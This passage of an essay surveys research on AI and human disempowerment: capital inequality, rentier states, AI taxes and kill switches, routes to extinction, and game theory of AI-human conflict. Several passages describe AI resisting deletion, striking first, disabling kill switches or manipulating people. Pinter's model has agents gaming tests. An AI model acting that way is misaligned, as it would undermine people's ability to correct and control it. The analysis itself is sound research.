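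Communication has benefits besides trade. People can warn one another and, unlike whales, can see a decline coming. They can also tell an AI system what would harm them, whereas orangutans couldn't tell a logging company. But a much cleverer system could use that communication to mislead them, and Friedman mentions manipulation as one way AI might take control.

Perhaps the largest difference is that people are designing the AI systems. Horses had no say in the design of the tractor, and apes had no say in what humans would want. Dogs show that one species can do a lot to shape another's motives, since breeders turned a predator into an animal that is usually eager to please. But breeding dogs took thousands of years, many failures did little harm, and the breeders were always cleverer than the dogs. AI developers have had far less time, can't yet be sure what goals their systems have learned,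 and may end up with systems cleverer than they are. Being the designers gives people a chance that no animal had, but it doesn't show how likely they are to use it well.

People and machines also need different things. Apes and farmers need the same warm, wet land, but data centres don't need food. That should make competition between people and machines milder, though separate habitats don't always protect a species, as whaling showed.

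The remaining factor is whether the dominant agents care about other species. Many people care about animals but still buy beef, timber and palm oil. Their concern has kept most large mammals from extinction but has been far too weak to stop most of the decline in wildlife. It has worked best where protecting animals required little sacrifice. By 1986, other products had replaced whale oil in nearly all its uses, and gorilla tourism brings in money. If AI systems cared about humans roughly as much as humans care about wildlife, people would probably survive somewhere. How many survived, and how well they lived, would depend on what else the AI systems used the land for.

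## Could people live on property, taxes or political power instead of wages?

People with enough property could live very well without wages, and a government could support everyone else by taxing a small part of a much larger economy. It is harder to say whether this would last. Property and benefits both depend on somebody enforcing the rules, and governments now have practical reasons to enforce them for people whose work they need.

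### A small holding at high returns

In the third section's example, where machines easily replace workers, the machines' owners would earn at least 20% a year after wear and tear, however many machines there were. Owners can't reinvest more than they earn, so if growth comes only from building more machines, they would have to earn at least 30% a year for output to grow by 30% a year.

At these rates, modest savings grow into a fortune. The table shows what happens to $10,000, after inflation, if the owner reinvests all the returns for 20 years and then lives on them.

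| Annual return | Value after 20 years | Yearly income from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $26,500 | $1,300 |
| 10% | $67,300 | $6,700 |
| 20% | $383,000 | $76,700 |
| 30% | $1,900,000 | $570,000 |

The 20-year wait is a problem because someone without wages still has to buy food in the meantime. Suppose the return is 20% a year and a person spends $20,000 at the end of each year. If they start with $100,000, the returns exactly cover their spending. If they start with $110,000, they have about $207,000 after 13 years, but if they start with $90,000, they have run out of money by then.

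### People who own nothing

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% own no shares, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025). The wealthiest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorest half own 1%. About 50% of the poorest half's wealth is in property, usually a home, which would be little use in an automated economy. The median US house costs as much as 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of the price is for an ageing building and a location near other people, not for land that might be useful for a robot factory.

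Economists often measure inequality with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and all capital earned the same return, the income coefficient would rise to about 0.75. It would probably go higher, because the coefficient for share ownership seems to be well over 0.9. The highest income coefficient recorded for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

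The gap could then keep widening. In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow indefinitely, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when accumulating machinery lowered its returns and raised wages because machines needed workers. Machines that need no workers would remove this check on inequality. Suppose two families start equally rich and earn 20% a year, but one reinvests four-fifths of its returns and the other two-fifths. After 30 years, the thriftier family is 8.5 times as rich as the other.

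Rich investors can also buy into private companies that small investors cannot. These companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument for a milder outcome, in which everyone gets equally good investment advice from AI and earns the same return. The gap between rich and poor would stop widening in percentage terms, but it would also stop closing, because nobody could get ahead by working hard or starting a company. People with no savings would be no better off than in the harsher outcome, because they would have nothing to earn a return on.

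Poor countries have a similar problem. For about 75 years they have, on average, grown faster than rich ones by bringing modern equipment to workers who had too little of it. If factories need no workers, low wages no longer give companies a reason to move them to poor countries.

Workers' savings also help to pay for automation, which might seem to give workers some hold over it. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, work out when that hold would end. They call the point *automation breakaway*: the owners of machines and AI systems save enough to finance all further automation themselves. These made-up figures show how it could happen:

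| | Before breakaway | After breakaway |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1,000 | 980 |
| Workers' income | 600 | 430 |
| Owners' income | 400 | 550 |
| Owners' savings, at 40% of income | 160 | 220 |
| Investment that automation requires | 200 | 210 |

At first, automation needs 40 units of workers' savings. Later it needs none, even though output has fallen, because more of the income goes to owners, who save more of it. Edhan and Hellman also find that far-sighted investors may begin to rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful to them. Breakaway doesn't necessarily make workers poorer, since AI that complements their work can raise their pay, but it would give investors one less reason to care whether workers have money.

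### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual disempowerment* is the loss of human influence as AI replaces people bit by bit in the economy, the state and culture, without any seizure of power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could leave people without effective property rights or political power.

Institutions serve people partly because people can put deliberate pressure on them by voting, striking or buying from somebody else. But institutions also depend on human work. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has to keep enough people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Even brutal governments have depended on people in this way, and have eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. This protection is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

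AI then replaces people one job at a time, for reasons that make sense to each employer. An employer can copy a machine, run it all night, and pay no payroll tax or minimum wage for it. Competition makes it hard for any one company to hold back, as in the production web story. People also stop training for work they expect machines to take over, which leaves employers with even less choice about using machines.

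As machines replace workers, people lose ways to pressure employers and governments. A strike costs an employer little if machines can do the strikers' work. A government funded by taxes on AI companies can ignore a tax revolt, and it gains less from educating children. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but military robots would refuse only if somebody had designed them to.

Losses in one area also make it harder to recover in another. Voters might demand a law to protect jobs, but companies that profit from automation can spend some of those profits lobbying against it and changing voters' minds. If people also get their news, entertainment and companionship from AI systems, they may find it harder to agree that anything is wrong or to organize against it.

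Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, investments or benefits may make people richer than they are today, but most economic activity no longer serves them and they can't redirect it. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because machines outbid them for land and energy, or because nobody maintains the supply chains that bring them food.

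Relative disempowerment need not become absolute disempowerment. People who received a thousandth of the income of an enormous economy could still eat well if their property was safe and land hadn't become too expensive. But they would have little power to do anything about it if either condition failed.

### Countries that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their money from sources other than their citizens' work. In *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) compare a government funded by AI profits to *rentier states* such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are funded largely by oil. They argue that these states have less incentive to look after their people.

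Venezuela's economy collapsed in the 2010s and millions of people left. Saudi Arabia and Oman, by contrast, provide their citizens with free schooling and health care and don't tax their wages, but citizens can't vote their rulers out. These cases suggest that a government with oil money can rule without its people's consent, but that it won't always let them become poor.

Norway has avoided both problems. It saves its oil revenue in a state fund, spends a small part of the fund each year, and is one of the richest and most democratic countries in the world. But it was already a stable democracy with a competent civil service when oil companies made their first big discovery there in 1969, so voters could decide what to do with the money before anyone had become powerful by controlling it. Norway's success is a good argument for deciding early who will own AI wealth, but little reason to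 expect that a country that waits will do as well.

Alaska also has an oil fund, and pays residents a yearly dividend from it. The dividend is very popular, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans lost some spending money, but anyone with no other income would have been in serious trouble.

The comparison is also incomplete, because oil replaces only some of what a government needs from people. Norway still taxes wages, Saudi Arabia still needs human police and soldiers, and no government has ever stopped needing people altogether. When protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. Fear of unrest can evidently make a government generous to people whose taxes it doesn't need, but a government with an automated police force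 would have less to fear.

### Voters, owners and resistance

People who own obedient machines could tell them to grow food, as in the fifth section, and people who elect the government could have it tax the owners. Trammell and Patel argue that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to encourage hard work by letting people keep most of what they earn, and because voters tend to think inherited wealth is less deserved than wages.

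*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) points out that rich countries also already support many people whose labour employers don't value much. The elderly, the largest group, are an encouraging example, but they vote, many paid taxes for decades, and younger workers expect to be old one day. The workers who pay for pensions could also stop paying or stop working if the government broke its promises, but that pressure would disappear if nobody's work were needed.

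Making AI systems obedient wouldn't fully resolve the concern raised by Kulveit and colleagues either, because it matters whom the systems obey. A system that faithfully serves a company's managers will help them lobby against a tax on the company. A government's systems may serve whoever is in office, including someone who doesn't want to hold another election. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is not enough, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping people's gradual loss of influence.

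Another objection is that people would fight back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises accounts of gradual decline for describing a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. These accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, and they don't specify the social mechanisms involved. People react to what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, workers who expect AI to make them powerless might form movements, elect new governments or restrict the technology long before it could replace them.

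This is a fair criticism of gradual disempowerment as a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues give a partial mechanism for why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, which is that money, politics and culture undermine one another, but they don't estimate how strong each effect is. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) offers a more specific mechanism, in which governments chase visible crises and lose the expertise to deal with slow ones. In Sahoo's simulation, governments pass the point of no return in 15 to 20 years, but the equations are Sahoo's own, so that range is not evidence about any real government.

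Resistance might not help, either. Jedlička expects conflict over AI to send history in one of several directions, some of them possibly violent. A general strike would also be powerful in an economy that was 50% automated, but almost useless in one that was 99% automated. So the objection gives more reason to expect an early fight than to expect people to win a later one.

### Would people keep their capital?

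The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in the essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that owning capital won't protect people. One of Kulveit's co-authors summarises the argument in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay. According to this summary, rapid technological change creates new kinds of capital, and investors can't buy a share of everything because they don't know what all the new assets are or what they are worth. AI systems will have this information, so they will end up with the best assets, and the human share of capital will fall to roughly zero.

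Something like this happened to Europe's landed aristocrats. They owned most of the wealth before the Industrial Revolution and mostly kept their land, but factory owners became richer and eventually more powerful.

People can grow richer even as their share of all capital shrinks. Suppose their investments grow by 20% a year while the economy grows by 30%. After 20 years, they are 38 times as rich, but their share of all capital has fallen to a fifth of its original level. After 50 years, it is below 2% of that level. They would have lost most of their influence but could still buy far more manufactured goods than before. If the price of land rose as fast as the economy, however, they could afford only a fifth as much land after 20 years.

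The disagreement is partly about whether the gains from AI investing would go to humans or to the AI systems themselves. Trammell and Patel assume that the best AI advisers will invest for human clients, who would then share in any advantage the advisers have. Millidge's conclusion requires AI systems to keep the gains, either because the law lets them own property or because owners can't tell what their systems are doing. In *Dos Capital*, thezvi points out that Trammell and Patel's argument also depends on a more basic assumption, that the world will continue to support human life.

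Trammell and Patel also suggest that people could keep political power without being useful, because power can come from the ability to do damage. They compare power to exercise, which people once got from their work. When machines took over the heavy jobs, many people gained weight, and the remedy was to go to the gym rather than bring back manual labour. Society might likewise have to create sources of power on purpose.

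The commenter replies that the most obvious weapon, an engineered virus, would mostly hurt other people, so a state would have less to fear from one the more it relied on machines. A large population that could make such weapons would also threaten the state, which might prefer to keep that population small or under close watch. This reply seems right about viruses but is less convincing about forms of power that work against machines.

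### Cash, shares and switches

Trammell and Ho compare proposals for sharing AI's gains by how much control they give people over the capital itself. The table follows their order, from least control to most, and adds what each proposal would depend on.

| Arrangement | What people would have | Who or what would have to keep cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts | Rich owners |
| Basic income | Regular cash payments from the state | The government, and the companies it taxes |
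| State wealth fund | Dividends or services from capital that the state owns | The government, as owner |
| Basic capital | Shares in their own names | Courts and companies |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Shares, and devices that can shut down particular machines | The devices themselves |

A basic income is the simplest of these options, and rapid growth would make it cheap. Paying $20,000 a year to everyone in the United States would cost a little over a fifth of today's GDP, but only about 2% of GDP in an economy ten times as large. However, people without an effective vote could not stop a government from reducing the payments, as Alaska's government did with its own.

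Leaders of AI companies have begun to propose several of these arrangements. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggests taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduces demand for labour. Sam Altman of OpenAI no longer thinks fixed cash payments would be enough, and prefers public wealth funds or giving everyone a share of computing power.

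Shares are harder to take away than a payment, because a government would have to confiscate them openly. They also keep paying if the company moves abroad. But people can sell them, and anyone who sold theirs in a fully automated economy might never earn enough to buy them back. Trammell and Ho therefore consider limits on selling shares or on borrowing against future payments.

Kill switches are meant to restore something like the right to strike, by letting an owner stop a machine much as workers can stop a factory by staying at home. Trammell and Ho present the idea mainly to show how far control could go, and they acknowledge immense risks if critical infrastructure is involved. For example, terrorists could steal the switches, or a capable AI system might disable them.

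### Taxes on AI

A tax on AI could pay for any of the arrangements that go through the state. Irwin and colleagues favour a *token tax*, named after the small chunks of text that AI companies use to measure and bill for the use of their models. At a 10% rate, a company owes the government 10 cents on each $1 of tokens it sells to a customer. The tax applies only to sales to final customers, so it doesn't discourage one business from using another's AI. Each country taxes the AI used there, which gives poorer countries some revenue even if all the data centres are elsewhere.

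To prevent cheating, the cloud companies that run the models would check the token counts that AI companies report. If that didn't work, the tax authority would charge a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the system itself. People who run models on their own computers could escape these checks, which Irwin and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Their proposal covers only Korinek and Lockwood's Stage 1, in which people are still the main consumers.

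Trammell and Patel want a progressive worldwide tax on capital, along with heavy taxes on large inheritances. Taxing capital would slow growth, because machine owners would have less to reinvest. They think the tax would be worth the slower growth, because they see it as essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

Owners could also avoid taxes by moving their capital. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If the investor puts all new investment in the other country and capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one in around a decade. If capital earns 100%, it takes less than a year. A robot factory could be built almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or space. A tax haven that attracted enough capital could outgrow the countries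 that wanted to punish it.

Land can't move, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. But natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, so a tax on them couldn't raise enough to stop wealth from becoming more unequal. It could still prevent poverty. In a US economy ten times its present size, 5% of income would be over $40,000 per person. Keeping everyone fed would take much less international cooperation than keeping incomes close together.

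### Enforcement without leverage

Korinek has suggested guaranteeing people a subsistence income, reserving certain resources for them, and steering technology towards uses that complement human work. A guaranteed income has the same weakness as any other payment from the state. Reserving resources would directly address the danger that machines outbid people for land. If farmland could be owned only by people, a solar company couldn't buy it at any price. But somebody would have to enforce the restriction, and nature reserves, which work in much the same way, often fail when rangers can't keep people out.

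Steering technology so that workers remain necessary could preserve their power to strike for a while. Trammell and Patel think this is hopeless as a permanent solution, because if wages kept rising, so would the reward for building a machine that could replace workers.

In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) assess eleven policies by whether they give people agency and democratic power, protect their welfare, hold up across different scenarios, and are feasible. The agency criterion matters because a policy that does very well on welfare could still leave people entirely dependent on the goodwill of whoever pays them.

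A Google DeepMind research paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, used a system of AI agents to assess 24 policies. It recommends starting with a *negative income tax*, in which the government tops up low incomes. For example, with a threshold of $40,000 and a rate of 50%, someone who earned nothing would receive $20,000, and someone who earned $20,000 would receive $10,000. This makes good sense while it is unclear how many jobs will disappear, because the payments rise automatically as wages fall. But it doesn't give people any leverage over the government that pays them.

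The obvious response is to act while people still have that influence. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass AI taxes before they lose the incentive to do so. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* similarly argues for strengthening social safety nets before automation speeds up.

But a law passed in time still has to be enforced later. Police officers, judges and tax inspectors do that now, and if machines took over their jobs, the law would work only as long as the machines kept enforcing it. Trammell and Patel think it may be easier to bind AI systems to a policy than it has ever been to bind people. If so, voters could have systems built that would keep paying benefits and protecting property even if a later government or owner ordered them to stop. But a small group that gained control of those systems first could make its own power permanent in the same way.

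## Could people survive alongside a machine-driven economy, and is the growth worth the risk?

People could survive alongside a machine-driven economy if they kept enough land, energy and food to live on, if nobody took these by force, and if the planet stayed habitable. Whether the growth would be worth the risk depends largely on how much better off people would be with many times their present income, and on whether AI would also help them live longer.

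### Three routes to extinction

A claim that humanity would go extinct needs more explanation than a claim that a disaster would happen. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people live all over the world in very different circumstances, so even an unprecedented catastrophe wouldn't automatically kill everyone. An argument that extinction would follow has to show why nobody could stop the harm and why no group could adapt to it.

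Machines could end up with everything people need just by outbidding them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that in an astronomically rich economy even a tiny share of income would be a fortune. Pueyo replies in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018) that this fails if growth is mostly in things like online services while food stays scarce.

This would only require the machines or their owners to keep buying land and energy for purposes other than feeding people, which takes money rather than weapons. The result could be mass starvation, but extinction is less likely, because every landowner would have to sell, including people who could see what had happened to everyone else. Starving people would also stop respecting property rights long before they all died, and the outcome would then depend on who was stronger. Mineral scarcity might also help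 people a little. Pueyo notes that human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, whereas computers need minerals that are getting scarcer, so machines could end up costing more than people for some work.

Taking resources by force requires much more. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) lists three requirements: goals that conflict with people's, the ability to anticipate how others will respond, and enough power to have some chance of winning. To survive after winning, an AI system would also have to keep the power stations running without people. Even a harmless goal could lead to conflict. For example, a system designed only to find prime numbers might still try to take all the electricity. War would also be possible with obedient AI, since two groups of people could set their systems against each other.

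Machines could also make the planet uninhabitable as a by-product of their activity. As the third section explained, using a hundred times as much energy as today would heat the Earth about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Using a thousand times as much would add ten times that heat, and energy use growing by 30% a year would go from the first level to the second in about nine years. Pueyo expects that very efficient technology wouldn't prevent this, because companies that get more out of each unit of energy tend to expand and use more energy overall. The machines' goals would only have to leave out the conditions people need, but their activity would also have to reach a planetary scale, and people would have to be unable to stop it. Heat harms computers too, so machines would have some reason to limit it, but computers can run where crops can't grow.

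### Why peace might pay

Salib and Goldstein are mainly concerned about the use of force. As a remedy, they propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them, as companies already can.

They expect conflict otherwise. A company can delete or retrain an AI system at any time, so a system whose goals differ from its owner's has a reason to resist, and people who expect resistance have a reason to strike first. In the game below, "attack" means anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, which for people includes deleting the AI. Only the relative size of the numbers matters.

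| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI gets 5,000, people get 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI gets 0, people get 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI does better by fighting back (1,000 instead of 0). If people leave it alone, it does better by attacking (5,000 instead of 3,000). People face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

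Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects the worst outcome. A contract not to fight doesn't help either, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

A ban on deleting AI systems might work, but only for some payoffs. Salib and Goldstein suppose that companies could still exploit the AI, but that the ban gives it 1,500 of the 5,000 that people would otherwise take. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, which would bring it 1,000, and people prefer the remaining 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if the total were only 3,999, no split could satisfy both sides, because the AI needs at least 1,000 and people need at least 3,000.

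Trade is different because both sides gain. Suppose an AI system designs a vaccine in return for some computing time, and each side gains 3. A court can enforce a deal this small. After 1,667 such deals, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than a successful attack would bring. Today an AI system can't rely on a deal like this, because its owner could take whatever it earned.

Trade is less likely to keep the peace if the two sides care more about the present than the future. In the model, an attack at any stage leaves the attacker with 5,000 in total, but a real AI system could presumably trade for years, keep its earnings and then attack. Continuing to trade is then the better choice only if the remaining deals are worth more than 5,000. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but if the discount is high enough, no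 number of deals is sufficient. If the first deal is worth 3 and each later deal is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000 (3 ÷ 0.001), so attacking is the better choice. The discount has to be below 0.06% per deal, which is equivalent to about 45% a year with 1,000 deals a year, but only 0.6% with ten. So peace depends on frequent trade, and on both sides expecting it to continue.

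Even when peace has the best outcome, a side that expects an attack should still attack, because it would end up with 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help with this too, by showing that people intended to cooperate.

There is some evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, trading Israeli and Palestinian shares made Israelis more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies were far closer in ability than people and advanced AI might be. And the Portuguese Inquisition, another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, went after the wealthiest merchants of Jewish descent despite their value to the economy, because they had the most to take.

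### When one side is much stronger

Salib and Goldstein accept that AI rights would make no difference if a system could defeat humanity with almost no effort or loss and had nothing to gain from trade. Their argument is about systems that are strong enough to threaten people but could still lose a conflict with them.

Within that range, a power gap can shrink people's share without causing a war. In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can therefore expect 40% from fighting, and would prefer any peaceful split that gave it more. The same calculation gives these results when the AI is stronger:

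| AI's chance of winning | Resources a war would destroy | What the AI expects from war | Share that peace could leave for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40–60% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 8–28% |
| 99% | 2% | 97% | 1–3% |

In the bottom row, peace is still possible, but people keep very little. They might live well if they kept 1% of an enormous economy, but they might starve if they kept only 1% of the farmland. An AI system whose chances of winning a conflict kept improving could also keep demanding a larger share.

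People who saw this coming would be tempted to attack while they could still win. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, a 2026 paper that analyzes a similar game, finds that conflict is the only stable outcome if an AI system would gain at least as much from fighting as from peace.

People could try to ensure that machines would still have much to lose from a war. Salib and Goldstein suggest an off-switch that works only some of the time, or a system that would cripple the production of AI chips if machines took over. Either could deter an attack without guaranteeing a human victory, as long as it made attacking too risky to be worthwhile. But such devices would carry the same risks of theft and accident as the kill switches in the previous section.

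*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that existing law would permit an off-switch even for AI systems that have rights. Courts already balance one person's rights against another's, and could require a fair procedure before anyone switched an AI system off. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that people can take an AI system offline temporarily without harming it permanently. The procedure would matter a great deal, because if a company could switch an AI system off whenever it liked, the system would again have its original reason for fighting.

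People would also need to keep having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that whether they do depends on which resources AI systems are short of. If chips are scarce, an AI system might hire people to look after its servers and pay them in electricity or medicines, because people don't need AI chips to live. If energy is scarce, it would do better to take over the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They add that a more capable AI might end the shortage, for instance by building fusion reactors. Even then, cheaper machines would push down what people could charge, as the sixth section explained, and it would take more deals for the gains from trade to outweigh those from an attack.

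### When machines can own property

Rights that prevented a war could still help machines price people out. In Korinek's model, even without violence, people die out when machines own all the land.

Suppose machines start with 1% of all wealth and reinvest enough for it to grow by 20% a year, while people spend more of their income, so their wealth grows by 5% a year. Machines would own half of all wealth after about 34 years and 90% after about 51, entirely through lawful purchases.

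Salib and Goldstein worry mainly that an AI system might use its wealth to become unbeatable, so they would attach duties to its rights. These duties would forbid it to improve its own abilities without human oversight or to buy weapons or political influence, and might require it to report how it used its computing power. Courts could fine a system that broke the rules, which they couldn't do if it owned nothing. Salib and Goldstein also oppose giving AI systems a right to privacy or to copy themselves.

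An AI system could obey all these rules and still buy up farmland. A law that reserved land for people would prevent this, but every such restriction also reduces what the AI stands to gain from peace.

The proposal by Arbel and colleagues for AI-run companies with human owners faces the same trade-off. A secure digital certificate would show which actions were the company's, and the managing AI could delegate parts of its authority to act for the company to other systems. The company would own computing power and pay damages when it caused harm. Its AI managers would protect its property because they needed it for their own goals. Human ownership could keep more of the wealth in human hands if the owners could withdraw it. But the more easily they could do so, the less the managers would have to lose in a conflict.

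*Against Coercion* (2026) goes furthest in the other direction, proposing that an AI system permanently own its *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computing power it needs to exist. One argument is that these rights would also protect AI systems from one another, which might give even a powerful one a reason to respect property. But a permanent right to computing power is in effect a permanent claim on electricity, and people have no such guarantee for food.

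### How much risk is the growth worth?

Some economists have asked how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting in return for faster growth. They imagine a planner who wants the greatest total welfare for people. Let W₀ be that welfare without advanced AI, W₁ the welfare with it if all goes well, and d the one-off chance that it kills everyone. The planner goes ahead if

(1 − d) × W₁ > W₀

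If AI would raise welfare from 100 to 125, the planner accepts a risk of up to 20%, because 80% of 125 is 100.

It is hard to work out how much welfare rises when people get richer, and the economist Charles Jones shows in *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) that this can completely change whether the growth is worth the risk. His working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), starts from an estimate that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times the average person's annual consumption of $40,000. A number called γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If today's consumption is set to 1 and today's welfare to 6, welfare at consumption c is 6 + ln c when γ is 1, and 7 − 1/c when γ is 2.

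| Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Welfare if γ = 1 | Welfare if γ = 2 | Welfare if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.495 |
| 100 | 10.6 | 6.99 | Just under 6.5 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 7 | 6.5 |

The parameter γ sets how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If γ is 1, every tenfold increase in consumption adds 2.3 to utility. If γ is 2, the first tenfold increase adds 0.9, and unlimited further growth could add only another 0.1. With γ at 2, a planner comparing unlimited wealth with today's consumption would accept at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction. Jones halves that limit to 7.1%, because people would have become richer even without AI.

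His full calculation assumes that, without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year, 1% of people die each year, and the planner discounts the future by another 1% a year. AI either raises growth to 10% a year or makes consumption infinite overnight. It may also halve the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100. The table shows the largest risk of extinction the planner would accept.

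| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Longer lives make such a difference because a second century of life may be worth about as much as the first, while a second million dollars is worth much less than the first.

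Jones also considers a risk that continues for as long as people use the AI. Suppose the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction each year. If γ is 1, the planner runs it for 40 years, which makes people 55 times as rich but carries a one-in-three chance of killing them all. If γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, which makes people 57% richer and carries a 4% total risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, the planner never starts, whether γ is 1 or 2. Jones says he made up these risks to illustrate the trade-off.

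Poorer people have more to gain from growth. With γ at 2, Jones's formula implies that someone with average US consumption would accept a 1.7% risk of extinction for a year of 10% growth. Someone with half as much would accept 4%, and someone with twice as much 0.8%. But everyone would face the same risk, so whoever made the decision would be risking the lives of people who might have refused.

### What the calculation leaves out

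The planner's rule assumes that people get the gains. If most of the extra output goes to machines or a few owners, as earlier sections suggest it might, average consumption overstates the benefit and the acceptable risk is lower. The rule also considers only two outcomes, success and extinction, so it leaves out futures in which people survive with little income or power.

If the planner gives future generations almost as much weight as the present one, the acceptable risk falls towards zero when AI only makes people richer, because so many future lives are at stake. But if AI also halves the death rate, Jones finds that the planner would accept a risk of over 90%, partly because fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

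That is still a very large gamble, and accepting it depends on treating a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is much worse. He also notes that waiting might be better than going ahead or giving up, if safety research could reduce the risk in the meantime.

Growiec and Prettner apply a similar test to a takeover by AI, which they expect to be irreversible. In their best case, a benevolent AI runs a fully automated economy for people's benefit. In the bad cases, a misaligned AI causes extinction, either immediately or later, after a chance event or when it gains a new ability. A planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to reduce the danger, and might reject transformative AI altogether if some remained. Abundance can outweigh extinction only if welfare has no upper limit,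 and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety.

Jones's formula shows why these payments are so large. If γ is 2 and growth is ignored, people would give up 5.7% of their consumption every year to remove a one-off 1% risk of extinction. At Jones's rates, an extinction a century from now matters only about 14% as much as one today, which many people would see as a fault in the method.

### Can markets keep AI in line?

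Most misaligned AI would do less damage than this. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which AI agents waste some of the computing power companies give them. The agents optimize partly for the company's profit and partly for a score that its owner doesn't value. For example, a coding agent might focus on passing tests instead of writing software that works.

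To some extent, market prices discourage agents from wasting computing power. When agents waste more of it, companies have less useful AI for their staff to work with, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining bit of useful AI work more profitable, so an agent that cares about profit does more of it. This particular correction comes at the workers' expense and wouldn't exist in an economy without them.

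A shared danger has the opposite effect. In Pinter's model, wasted computing power raises the chance of an accident that destroys part of everyone's output. If an accident would destroy 60% of output, owners keep 94% of their profits on average when the chance of an accident is 10%, but only 70% when it is 50%. The agent keeps its test score either way, so useful work becomes less attractive as an accident becomes more likely. Agents then waste more computing power, which raises the chance of an accident further. The same economy can therefore settle into a good state with little waste or a bad one with a lot.

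In the basic model, companies buy too much AI because each bears only part of the risk it creates. When there are two industries, they can buy too little instead. In one example, more AI in the industry that makes devices leaves software relatively scarce, so the price of software rises and the agents that write it go back to useful work.

Checking on the agents doesn't fully solve the problem either. If all companies check more, wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and undoes some of the benefit. But Pinter finds that moving a little money from buying AI to checking it can still make people better off.

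Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values. Their central answers implied a single state with relatively little waste "for now". This is weak evidence because it consists of AI systems' opinions about how AI systems behave.

### The case against growth as a goal

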